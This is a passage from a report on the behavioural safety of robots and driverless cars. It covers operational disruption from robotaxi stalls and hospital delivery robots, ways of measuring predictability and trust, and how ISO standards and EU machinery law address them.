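Fear can also make physical accidents more likely. Kirschner and colleagues cite aviation research showing that fear strengthens the startle reflex. A patient who fears the arm may therefore flinch at a small jerk that a calmer person would hardly notice, and could spill the tea if they are holding it.

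## How unexpected behaviour disrupts daily operations

Most unexpected behaviour injures nobody, but it can still disrupt work. For example, a delivery robot stops in a hospital corridor, a nurse walks over to see why, and the blood sample in the robot's drawer reaches the laboratory ten minutes late. Nobody files an accident report, even though the hospital has lost some of the work it bought the robot to do.

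### From stoppages to lost hours

Suppose a fleet of robots runs 10,000 missions a day across a group of hospitals. If 1% of them stop unexpectedly and each takes someone 6 minutes to clear, staff lose 10 hours a day. The stops also make staff wary. If they check 5% of the remaining 9,900 missions for one minute each, they lose another 8.25 hours a day on robots that were working properly.

Checks can cause stops too. A nurse may step in front of a robot to look at its screen, and the robot halts because someone is in its way. Suppose one check in ten does this, each halt takes 6 minutes to clear, and staff make about five checks for every stop they see, as they did before. The 495 checks then cause about 50 new stops, which prompt about 245 more checks, and so on. The total settles at

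total stops = S / (1 − kq),

where S is the number of stops that the robots cause by themselves, k is the number of checks per stop and q is the chance that a check causes a stop. Here S = 100, k = 4.95 and q = 0.1, which gives 198 stops.

| | Stops | Checks | Staff hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops only | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Stops and checks | 100 | 495 | 18.25 |
| Checks that sometimes cause stops | 198 | 980 | 36.1 |

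If k × q reached 1, the formula would have no finite answer. In practice, staff would by then be watching every run or have stopped using the robots. The real loop is probably weaker, because people who know they caused a stop have no reason to trust the robot less.

The figures are invented, and none of the field evidence below measures the whole loop, but each step is plausible on its own. *Advanced robotics and automation*, a briefing from the European Union's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), warns that operators who lack information can mistake routine behaviour for an error. It adds that a distrustful operator may watch a robot so closely that other tasks suffer. In the shape-placing experiment described earlier, people also corrected a competent robot unnecessarily.

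The 18.25 hours come to 6.6 seconds per mission over 10,000 missions. Whether that is a lot depends on how much time a mission saves. The fleet loses about 5% of its benefit if each mission saves a person two minutes, but two-thirds if each saves only ten seconds because someone still has to load and unload the robot.

The disruption also depends on when the robots stop. Staff can clear 100 stops one by one if they are spread over a day, but not if they all happen at once.

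### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Drivers expect a car at a dark junction to treat it as a four-way stop and take its turn. Waymo's driverless taxis follow the same rule, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a taxi sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that its choice is safe. The taxis sent so many requests during the outage that a backlog formed, and some sat at junctions waiting for a reply.

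Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages in the area affected by San Francisco's December power outage, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a City Hall hearing in March 2026. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* adds that the count covers stops of at least two minutes. Some cars must have stopped more than once, because the company told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 had entered the area. Some accounts of the hearing nevertheless reported the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

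Much of the disruption affected people who were not using the taxis. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, records that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. More than 60 cars had to be retrieved manually, mostly by Waymo's roadside crews and tow trucks. First responders moved at least two cars themselves, and the city's head of emergency management said they had become "default roadside assistance".

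The cars were following Waymo's safety rules. The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. Such a system can cope well for years and then fail quickly. If 20 remote workers each answer one request a minute, cars hardly wait when 15 requests arrive a minute. At 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait half an hour. At the time of the hearing, Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

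A comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so a remote worker might have to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance, telling Mass Transit that the cars could have resolved the jams if the company had let them drive without the extra human check. Their record at 7,000 dark signals gives his claim some support. But the cars presumably request the check at junctions where their confidence is lowest, so their success elsewhere doesn't show that they would have crossed those junctions safely.

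Waymo paused its service that evening and directed its cars to pull over and park. It later apologised, gave the cars more information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and said it had improved staffing for major incidents. At the hearing, its representatives would not say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more capacity.

Outside San Francisco, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin the day before the hearing. In June, EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported that Texas would require licences and emergency plans. By July, the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, according to Moon's *NHTSA calls out autonomous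 cars for interfering with first responders* (2026).

### A fleet that stopped together

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Reuters (2026) quotes a traffic police officer who put the number at 100 or more. According to AP, some passengers were left surrounded by fast-moving traffic, when they might reasonably have expected a faulty car at least to pull over.

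A message on one passenger's screen said that staff would arrive in five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached customer service and then got out without help. *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), from the news site 凤凰网科技, reports that the emergency line cut another passenger off several times, and that the company's ordinary helpline answered only after more than 20 calls.

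The police reported no injuries, though Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) describes minor collisions and passengers stranded on an expressway. It also reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops. If so, the cars were following their safety rules, as in San Francisco. Stopping may be the best choice for a single car that can no longer rely on its systems, but it is a poor one for 100 cars on busy roads at once. Li and colleagues' panel similarly argues that a vehicle may sometimes have to break a minor traffic rule, such as a very low speed limit in a car park, to avoid becoming an obstruction.

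Most of the lost work came after the cars had been moved. Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. Bloomberg then reported, in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), that China had stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles. No company could add cars to its fleet, start a pilot or enter another city, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. The halt therefore also affected companies whose cars had kept running. Bloomberg's report relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it.

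San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China began allowing permits again in July. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in August, but only to outlying districts. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), some people there got rides, while others waited a long time and no car accepted their request. At the service's reported peak of 20 rides a day per car, a car would miss about 2,400 rides in four idle months.

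By early September, the company had still not published the cause. Without it, passengers and officials cannot easily judge whether the fault could happen again, so caution is reasonable.

### Braking for no visible reason

A driver who sets cruise control on an empty motorway expects the car to hold its speed. From late 2021, many Tesla owners complained that their cars braked suddenly with nothing ahead. NHTSA (2026) investigated 695,000 cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years and closed the case on 29 June 2026, more than four years after opening it.

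Typically, a car at motorway speed slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds. At the extremes, that means anything from gentle braking (1.5 metres per second squared) to nearly an emergency stop (8.9 metres per second squared). Many drivers reported that it happened on sunny days with shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lane.

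NHTSA received 1,182 complaints and Tesla received 25,731. After removing duplicates, the agency counted about 25,900, or roughly 37 for every 1,000 cars. It found no crashes or injuries, but drivers had to watch for the fault and correct it.

This case differs from the robotaxi stoppages because the cars had no evident safety reason to slow down. NHTSA distinguishes the fault from automatic emergency braking, which comes with audible and visual warnings. Some of the data coincided with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. In February and March 2022, Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

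NHTSA closed the investigation because it saw little danger to drivers, but said that closing it did not mean there was no defect. The fault caused no crashes, but it defeated much of the purpose of cruise control, because drivers can't relax much when they have to be ready to press the accelerator at any moment.

### Delivery robots in hospitals and shops

Even a hospital delivery robot that never breaks down takes up staff time, because someone has to load and empty it. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) treats each robot mission as a request for help. The study simulated two robots working alongside human transporters, using 33,079 real transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg.

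In one model, each specimen takes nearly six minutes of staff time, not counting the walk to the robot: 1 minute to load, about 2 minutes to coordinate with the robot, 0.8 minutes to receive and 2 minutes to clean up. Faults occur in 2% of missions and take 12 minutes to fix on average, which adds only 0.24 minutes per mission. On these assumed figures, eliminating faults would save little staff time.

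The robots also tended to need help when transporters were busy. When the dispatch software chose missions to keep deliveries on time, 46% of robot missions began while no transporter was free, compared with 18% when it chose missions at random. Average delays were lowest with human transport alone. However, the simulated hospital had plenty of transporters, so robots might do better in one that is short of staff.

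Managers who count only completed trips can miss these disruptions. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) argues that a robot's trip does not necessarily free a block of time that a nurse can use for care. Five minutes saved across ten short, separate intervals may not be useful to anyone.

In *An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant*, nurses who tried a robotic assistant on a ward said it was cumbersome to fetch an item, load it into the robot and start the robot from its dashboard. They said it was more straightforward to take the item to the patient themselves. Some said that unreliability would deter them from using the robot. If nurses delivered items themselves instead, the robot would carry very little even when it was working.

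*Retaining Healthcare Workers*, a review, describes a survey by Huang and colleagues in which nurses who put more effort into keeping robots running reported more time pressure and more missed care. The link with time pressure was weak, with a standardised coefficient of 0.16, where 0 means no relationship. In another survey in the review, by Chang and colleagues, nurses who felt that robots let them concentrate on nursing were more satisfied with their jobs. Neither survey shows what caused what, since nurses on an overstretched ward may have less patience with robots to begin with.

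Street delivery robots also shift work onto other people. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) reports fieldwork in which human operators quietly followed robots that seemed to be travelling alone. In the shops, staff had to acknowledge arrival alerts, enter preparation times and load the food. If an order was too big for one robot, they split it and called another through an "SOS" feature in the app. Human riders used to share this coordination. One worker said, "I'm alone at the counter and can't keep up." The robots may have been working exactly as designed, but the supposedly autonomous service needed more human help than expected.

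### Lost time and lost trust

A robot can disrupt the work of people who trust it, although disruption is easily mistaken for distrust. The dispatcher who was on hold for 53 minutes would have lost that time even with complete confidence in Waymo's driving. A nurse who frees a stalled robot every morning may still trust it to reach the laboratory once it is moving.

The two problems need different remedies. If engineers halved the stops in the 10,000-mission example, staff would immediately save 5 hours a day, but the 8.25 hours of checking would continue until they noticed the improvement and believed it would last. A reassuring announcement might reduce the checking but would not free stalled robots. A hospital can tell the problems apart by recording whether the robot had already stopped or asked for help when someone stepped in. If it had done neither, the person may have distrusted the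 robot or misread its normal behaviour.

Some extra checking is justified. With a 1% chance of failure, a one-minute check on a random mission is worthwhile only if catching a failure saves more than 100 minutes. Catching a failed lunch delivery wouldn't save that much, but catching a failed delivery of a blood sample from a patient in intensive care might. A nurse who checks only missions of the second kind has calibrated trust in the robot.

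Complaints are a poor measure of either problem. NHTSA found that complaints about Tesla's braking coincided with publicity, including a recall and the opening of the investigation. The number may have risen because more drivers learned they could complain, even if the cars braked no more often than before.

### How far people adapt

One objection to these figures is that people get used to robots. If a robot always stops at the same fire door, staff soon learn to prop the door open or give the robot a push. Suppose experience cuts the time to clear a stop from 6 minutes to 2, and the share of normal missions that staff check from 5% to 1%. The daily loss in the example then falls from 18.25 hours to 5, even though the robots stop just as often.

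Tesla's drivers adapted in this sense by learning to press the accelerator. But NHTSA's count doesn't show why complaints fell. The updates may have fixed the braking, or owners may have grown used to it, stopped using cruise control, or stopped bothering to report the problem.

Field studies in hospitals suggest that how well staff adapt to a robot depends heavily on the setting. Mutlu and Forlizzi observed the same delivery robot in different units of one hospital. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* summarises their results: staff on a busy internal medicine ward hardly tolerated the robot and found its interruptions disturbing, while the obstetrics unit received it differently. Siwek and Świetlicka, describing the same study, attribute the contrast to workload and interruptions. The robot had the same quirks in both units, so consistency alone was not enough for staff to accept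 it. People also need time to learn a robot's quirks and enough room in their workload to deal with them.

Longer studies offer only modest evidence that staff adapt to robots. Siwek and Świetlicka cite a seven-month study on a nuclear medicine ward, where a delivery robot combined with a communication app had no direct effect on how far nurses walked or how stressed they were. This counts against the idea that such robots steadily wear people down, but the nurses also gained no measurable relief. In a long-term trial at a care hospital, acceptance among staff was mixed. Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues (2024), in *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, reviewed 40 studies of robots in hospitals and concluded that most barriers to using them stemmed from organisational problems. This suggests that changing rotas and procedures could help as much as nurses' patience.

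Adaptation can also hide work without removing it. If a nurse learns to meet the robot at the lift because it often gets stuck there, the robot's log records an uninterrupted mission. The hospital will count this as an improvement, although the nurse now makes the trip every time, even when the robot would have managed alone.

People can't adapt to something they have never seen. Small power cuts had given Waymo and San Francisco's emergency services some practice, but not in handling hundreds of cars sending requests for help at once. Ward staff who had learned to deal with one stuck robot would be similarly unprepared if all their robots got stuck during an emergency.

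The dispatch software can make some of the adjustments instead of the staff. In one version of Siwek and Świetlicka's simulation, the software sent a robot only when idle workers were available to help. This halved the number of calls to staff and reduced delays, mainly because the hospital used its robots less.

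## How behavioural safety is measured and required

A hospital can use logs to count how often its robots call for help, but the logs don't show when a robot surprises a patient, for example by moving a cup towards their face when they expected it on the table. To find that out, someone has to question patients or watch what they do, and the two methods can give different results.

### What each measure picks up

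| Measure | What the tester records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy | Whether people correctly say what the robot will do next | Whether they knew in time to act on it |
| Time to infer the goal | How long people watch before they name the right goal | Odd movements after they have recognised the goal |
| Surprise ratings | How unexpected people say a movement was | Reactions that people forget or explain away |
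| Trust questionnaires | How willing people say they are to depend on the robot | What they do when it asks for something |
| Perceived-safety questionnaires | How safe people say they feel | Dangers they haven't noticed |
| Physiological signals | Changes in pulse, sweating, hormones or brain activity | The cause of the change |
| Interventions and overrides | How often people stop or correct the robot | People who have given up correcting it |
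| Avoidance and withdrawal | How often people keep away or pull back | People who can't move away |

Prediction accuracy is the measure closest to behavioural safety as this report uses the term. The tester stops the robot partway through a movement and asks an observer what it will do next. The score depends on how many answers the observer can choose from. Someone guessing at random between "hand over the cup" and "put it on the table" is right half the time, but only a quarter of the time if "wait for me" and "stop because of a fault" are also options. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore want anyone who reports how quickly people infer a goal to list the possible goals and say how long people watched.

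A correct prediction can also come too late. If a patient needs 1.5 seconds to get a hand under the cup but recognises the handover only one second before the cup arrives, the test still counts the prediction as a success, even though the patient isn't ready. Being asked to predict the robot's behaviour makes people watch it more closely than they would while reading a newspaper, so they will probably predict it less well on the ward than in the test.

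Hindsight can distort ratings given afterwards. In the tea-order study, people seemed to persuade themselves that they would have expected the movements that had helped them. The volunteers who went along with a faulty robot's odd requests showed that trust questionnaires are a poor guide to behaviour. According to Pagliarani and colleagues, researchers have mostly relied on a single questionnaire after a brief encounter, but it is more informative to record how people use the robot, how closely they monitor it and when they step in.

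People's behaviour also needs interpreting. A patient who never stops the robot arm may be happy with it or may be unable to reach the stop button. Physiological signals can be measured without interrupting people to ask questions, but a faster pulse could come from fear of the arm or from the effort of sitting up.

Some of these problems are smaller when testers compare what people believe with what the robot does. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest asking people to estimate, for instance, how often the robot succeeds, and subtracting the measured rate. Suppose the arm completes 90 of 100 handovers, half the patients expect 100 and the other half expect 80. The average error is zero, although every patient is wrong. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore want testers to report overestimates and underestimates separately. They also want all the measures reported side by side, not combined into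 one trustworthiness score.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes the safe-success rate, which is the share of all trials in which the robot completes the task without an unacceptable violation. Suppose that in 100 handovers the arm delivers 95 cups, but in five of those deliveries the gripper passes too close to the patient's face. The success rate is 95% and the safe-success rate is 90%. A delivery with an unexplained pause would still count as a safe success, unless the testers had decided beforehand that such a pause was a violation.

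### Why a good average can hide a lunge

Suppose patients rate 300 handovers for predictability on a five-point scale. The average rating for 299 of them is 4.5. In the other, the arm lunges at the patient, who gives it a 1. The overall average is 4.49, and a hospital that saw only this figure would have no reason to look for the lunge.

Counting lunges separately solves that problem but raises another, because a short test may not include one. If the arm lunges in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no lunge in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

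(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 runs without a lunge, p is 0.0099, or about 1%. A quick approximation is 3/n. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of nearly 1%. The table applies that rate to a hospital with 10,000 handovers a year.

| Runs without a lunge | 95% upper bound on the rate | Lunges a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
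| 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

At one minute each, 30,000 handovers would take 500 hours. A simulator could run them much faster, but it would have to reproduce how patients move, and somebody would have to check the simulated movements against those of real patients.

The calculation also assumes that the arm's chance of lunging on each run is independent of the other runs. Suppose the 300 runs involve ten patients with 30 runs each, and the arm lunges because of something about the patient, such as a white sleeve that the camera mistakes for the cup. The test then contains only ten independent chances to find the fault. With n = 10, the upper bound is 26% of patients. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* similarly recommends grouping automatically generated test scenes by cause, so that many versions of one problem don't look like broad coverage.

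Records from daily use add many more runs, but the survey warns that a lack of recorded harm may reflect limited use, cautious users or chance. It recommends reporting the worst outcome seen, how severe each violation was and how much human intervention the robot needed. If the hospital's robot receives a software update, its earlier clean runs are evidence only about the old version, unless the developer can show that the update leaves the arm's movements unchanged.

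### A test procedure for the cup handover

Pagliarani and colleagues describe how a team might evaluate the soft-armed humanoid in their version of the cup handover. The team first records what each group of people (patients, staff and visitors) expects, how vulnerable they are and what contact they accept. It then sets safety limits for each group, and uses the cautious ones whenever the robot can't tell who is in front of it.

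Next, the team measures the robot's physical safety by estimating the highest contact forces across the arm's speeds, loads and positions. It also chooses a tolerance α, the share of cases in which the real safety margin is allowed to be smaller than the robot predicted. Suppose the force limit is 100 newtons, α is 1% and the robot predicts a margin of at least 0.2 for its next movement. The force should then exceed 80 newtons in no more than about three of 300 validation trials. If the predicted margin is zero or less, the robot has to choose another action or use a fallback.

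To measure intelligibility, the team uses demonstrations and corrections from patients and bystanders to model how they expect the robot to move, then scores its movements against that model. The team then tests whether new participants can tell early enough where and when the cup will arrive. It also compares expected with measured forces and notes any discomfort or pulling back.

The developers use the results to guide the redesign. They might reward the policy for predictable movement when its prediction of the patient's movement is uncertain, and for speed when there is more room and less uncertainty. They could also offer a demonstration to patients who overestimate the danger. The team repeats all the tests after each change, because improving one thing can make another worse. For example, a softer arm hits with less force but is harder to control.

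Pagliarani and colleagues present the procedure as part of a research agenda, and it has not yet been validated. It requires the robot to keep its predicted force margin above zero, but sets no similar threshold for how early patients must understand the handover. A team that followed every step and found that patients typically recognise the handover after 1.2 seconds would still have to decide for itself whether that is acceptable.

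### What technical standards cover

Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. A manufacturer that claims to follow a standard must meet its requirements, while guidance documents only offer advice.

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 revision absorbed ISO/TS 15066, previously a separate specification for robots that work alongside people, according to The Robot Report. Feng and colleagues explain that the specification defines ways for people and robots to work together and lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate. A tester can check an arm against these limits with instruments. The limits don't test predictability, so an arm could meet them all while taking a path that no worker foresees.

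ISO 13482 comes closer to covering the hospital arm. ISO (2014) wrote the first edition for personal care robots, including mobile servants and robots that carry people. In June 2026, ISO still listed that edition as current, and the second edition was a final draft awaiting approval. The draft covers service robots in personal and commercial use, and sets requirements for physical contact and functional safety. It excludes medical applications, so a hospital would first have to establish whether bringing a patient water counts as one. BSI's *ISO/TR 23482-2* gives worked examples of how to apply ISO 13482, but only as guidance.

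The new edition will not set a pass mark for predictability either, according to technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee. In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026), Lee objects that the update covers hazards and risk assessment but has no limits or test methods for the complexities of working with a robot.

Feng and colleagues name ISO 21448 and UL 4600 among the main reference points for behavioural safety. ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that remain when every part works as designed, such as a camera mistaking a shadow for an obstacle. Under UL 4600, the developer of an autonomous product writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. Both standards suit deviations that occur without a fault, but neither sets a threshold for how predictable a robot must be to people.

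A safety case for the hospital arm might include the claim that first-time patients know where the cup will arrive at least one second before it does. The developer would have to justify the one second, name the software version and describe the patients who took part in the tests. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that the developer should state which changes would require new evidence. Predictability can then be tested, but against a criterion the developer chose.

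Humanoids have no finished standard of their own. Prather notes in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that no current standard fully addresses the risks of a robot that has to keep its balance. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability. The anonymous website Humanoid Liability dates the draft to May 2025 and estimates 18 to 36 months until the final version, though an unsigned estimate deserves little weight. The draft's title emphasises stability, and a rule about stability could make falls rarer without making it easier for people to tell what the robot will do next.

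### What the IEEE study group recommended

A study group at the engineering association IEEE considered more than balance. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents the group's advice to standards bodies. The group collected 50 survey responses from experts and laypeople and drew on interviews with 12 non-engineers.

The group found that a movement can be technically safe and still feel unsafe, for instance when a humanoid swings a limb fast, steps suddenly or stands too close. It recommended that future standards do three things:

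- extend the contact rules of ISO/TS 15066 to humanoids, adding zones where a robot can fall safely and steadier stances when people are near;
- define how robots should move to signal what they intend;
- standardise how manufacturers tell users what a robot can do, so that people don't expect too much.

It also advised combining several kinds of signal, because a person may not see a light or hear a voice. It recommended giving coloured lights an agreed meaning. Pagliarani and colleagues similarly argue for signals that people learn once and recognise on any robot, as they do with traffic lights.

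Most survey respondents wrote about physical harm when asked what makes a humanoid safe. The researchers interpreted this as people overlooking psychological safety, and called for deliberate attention to it. Respondents may instead consider injury more important. The survey data can't show which interpretation is right, because the researchers collected opinions and didn't observe anyone with a robot.

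None of this advice is binding, and it sets no thresholds. Prather and Keller leave open how often a humanoid may acceptably malfunction in a given use. They suggest that IEEE could develop performance measures, the standards body ASTM could develop test methods, and ISO could set safety thresholds. Under that division of work, ISO would need an agreed measure of predictability before it could set a pass mark.

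### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, goes further than the standards by placing binding duties on manufacturers in its Annex III, some of which concern psychological stress and communication. The table lists the most relevant duties. The two marked with an asterisk apply only to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy.

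| Provision | What the manufacturer must do | What a tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.6 | Remove operators' psychological stress or reduce it to the minimum possible | No method or limit given |
| 1.1.6(e) | Take account of the need to avoid monitoring that requires long concentration | No time limit given |
| 1.1.6(g)* | Where relevant, adapt the machine to communicate its planned actions comprehensibly to operators | No test of comprehension given |
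| 1.3.7 | Adapt the prevention of contact risks and stress to how people share space or interact with the machine | No method or limit given |
| 1.2.1* | Keep the machine within its defined task and movement space | Whether it leaves that space |
| 1.2.1 | Prevent unexpected starts | Whether it starts without a command, for example after a reset |

Provision 1.1.6(g) comes closest to a legal duty to be understandable. It gives "what it is going to do and why" as examples of the planned actions to be communicated. A light that only shows the arm is busy would hardly meet this requirement, but the regulation doesn't specify how many operators must understand the message or how far in advance they must receive it. The requirements in the last two rows are easier to check but cover only part of the problem, since an arm that suddenly swings left over the bed has neither started unexpectedly nor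 left its movement space.

Provision 1.1.6(g) may also leave some people out, because it refers to operators. A nurse who starts the arm is clearly an operator, but a patient or a visitor may not be. Provision 1.3.7 is broader, since it covers stress from interacting with the machine and doesn't mention operators. It is also uncertain which robots have self-evolving behaviour, and the regulation's main list of definitions doesn't include the term. A manufacturer could argue that a learned policy stops evolving once training ends. Guidance can clarify a duty, though not create one, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) reported that the European Commission planned to publish some in 2026.

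Most of the regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Baker McKenzie notes that machinery placed on the EU market before then must comply with the 2006 directive, so a robot arm already in use on a ward will not have to meet the new provisions.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the regulation to require the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI systems to Annex III. The additions must apply by 2 August 2028, according to the text reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. They must reflect the EU's AI Act, whose requirements for such systems include human oversight. The amendment doesn't change the provisions on stress and planned actions. The Commission could use the additions to specify how manufacturers should test whether people understand a robot, but the amendment doesn't require it to.

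### The case for and against a pass mark

A numerical threshold would let an assessor reject a confusing robot. It would also keep a manufacturer from choosing whichever measure makes its product look best and calling the result comprehensible. Prather and Keller argue that regulators need standards precise enough to apply consistently, and that manufacturers need clear criteria to design for. Kirschner and colleagues' speed caps show that engineers can turn startle reactions into a limit that a robot can follow.

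The main objection is that expectations differ between people. Suppose a standard required 80% of people to predict the arm's next action, and 95% of nurses but only 50% of new patients could do so. The robot would pass with a panel of 20 nurses and 10 patients, which would average 80%, but fail with 10 nurses and 20 patients, which would average 65%. Expectations also differ between cultures. Prather and Keller note that people in some places may accept a robot touching them to get through a crowd, while in others custom calls for it to ask first or apologise. They consider it impossible to define the public's expectations perfectly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* likewise assumes no single performance threshold for all robots and uses.

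Designers may also optimise for the test if there is a pass mark. An arm that waited ten seconds before every movement and then moved slowly might be easy to predict, but few patients would want it. A developer could also tune the robot to the test scenes. Learned policies have already succeeded in standard scenes and then failed when an object was moved a few centimetres.

These objections apply more to a single universal number than to thresholds in general. Standards already set different force limits for different parts of the body, because a forearm tolerates more force than a face. A standard for predictability could similarly set separate limits for trained staff and first-time patients, and require the robot to pass with each group. That would make testing expensive. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of first-time patients can predict a handover, a manufacturer would need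 59 patients in a row to predict it correctly, and another 59 for each additional group.

The Machinery Regulation's noise rules could be a model for an easier first step. Manufacturers must state a machine's noise level in the instructions if it exceeds 70 decibels at the workstation, and describe the operating conditions, the measuring method and the uncertainty. Under a similar rule for predictability, a manufacturer might state that 44 of 50 first-time patients aged over 70 knew where the cup would arrive at least one second beforehand, and name the software version tested. A hospital could then compare two arms and set a minimum for its own patients. The rule would work only if every manufacturer used the same test and hospitals had someone who could interpret the results.

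Differing expectations are a much weaker objection to a standard for sudden lunges, because hardly any patient anywhere expects a robot arm to lunge at their face. A standard could limit how abruptly an arm may move near a person without first deciding what each culture considers polite. The difficulty is proof, because it takes about 30,000 runs without a lunge to show that lunges happen less than once in 10,000 handovers.
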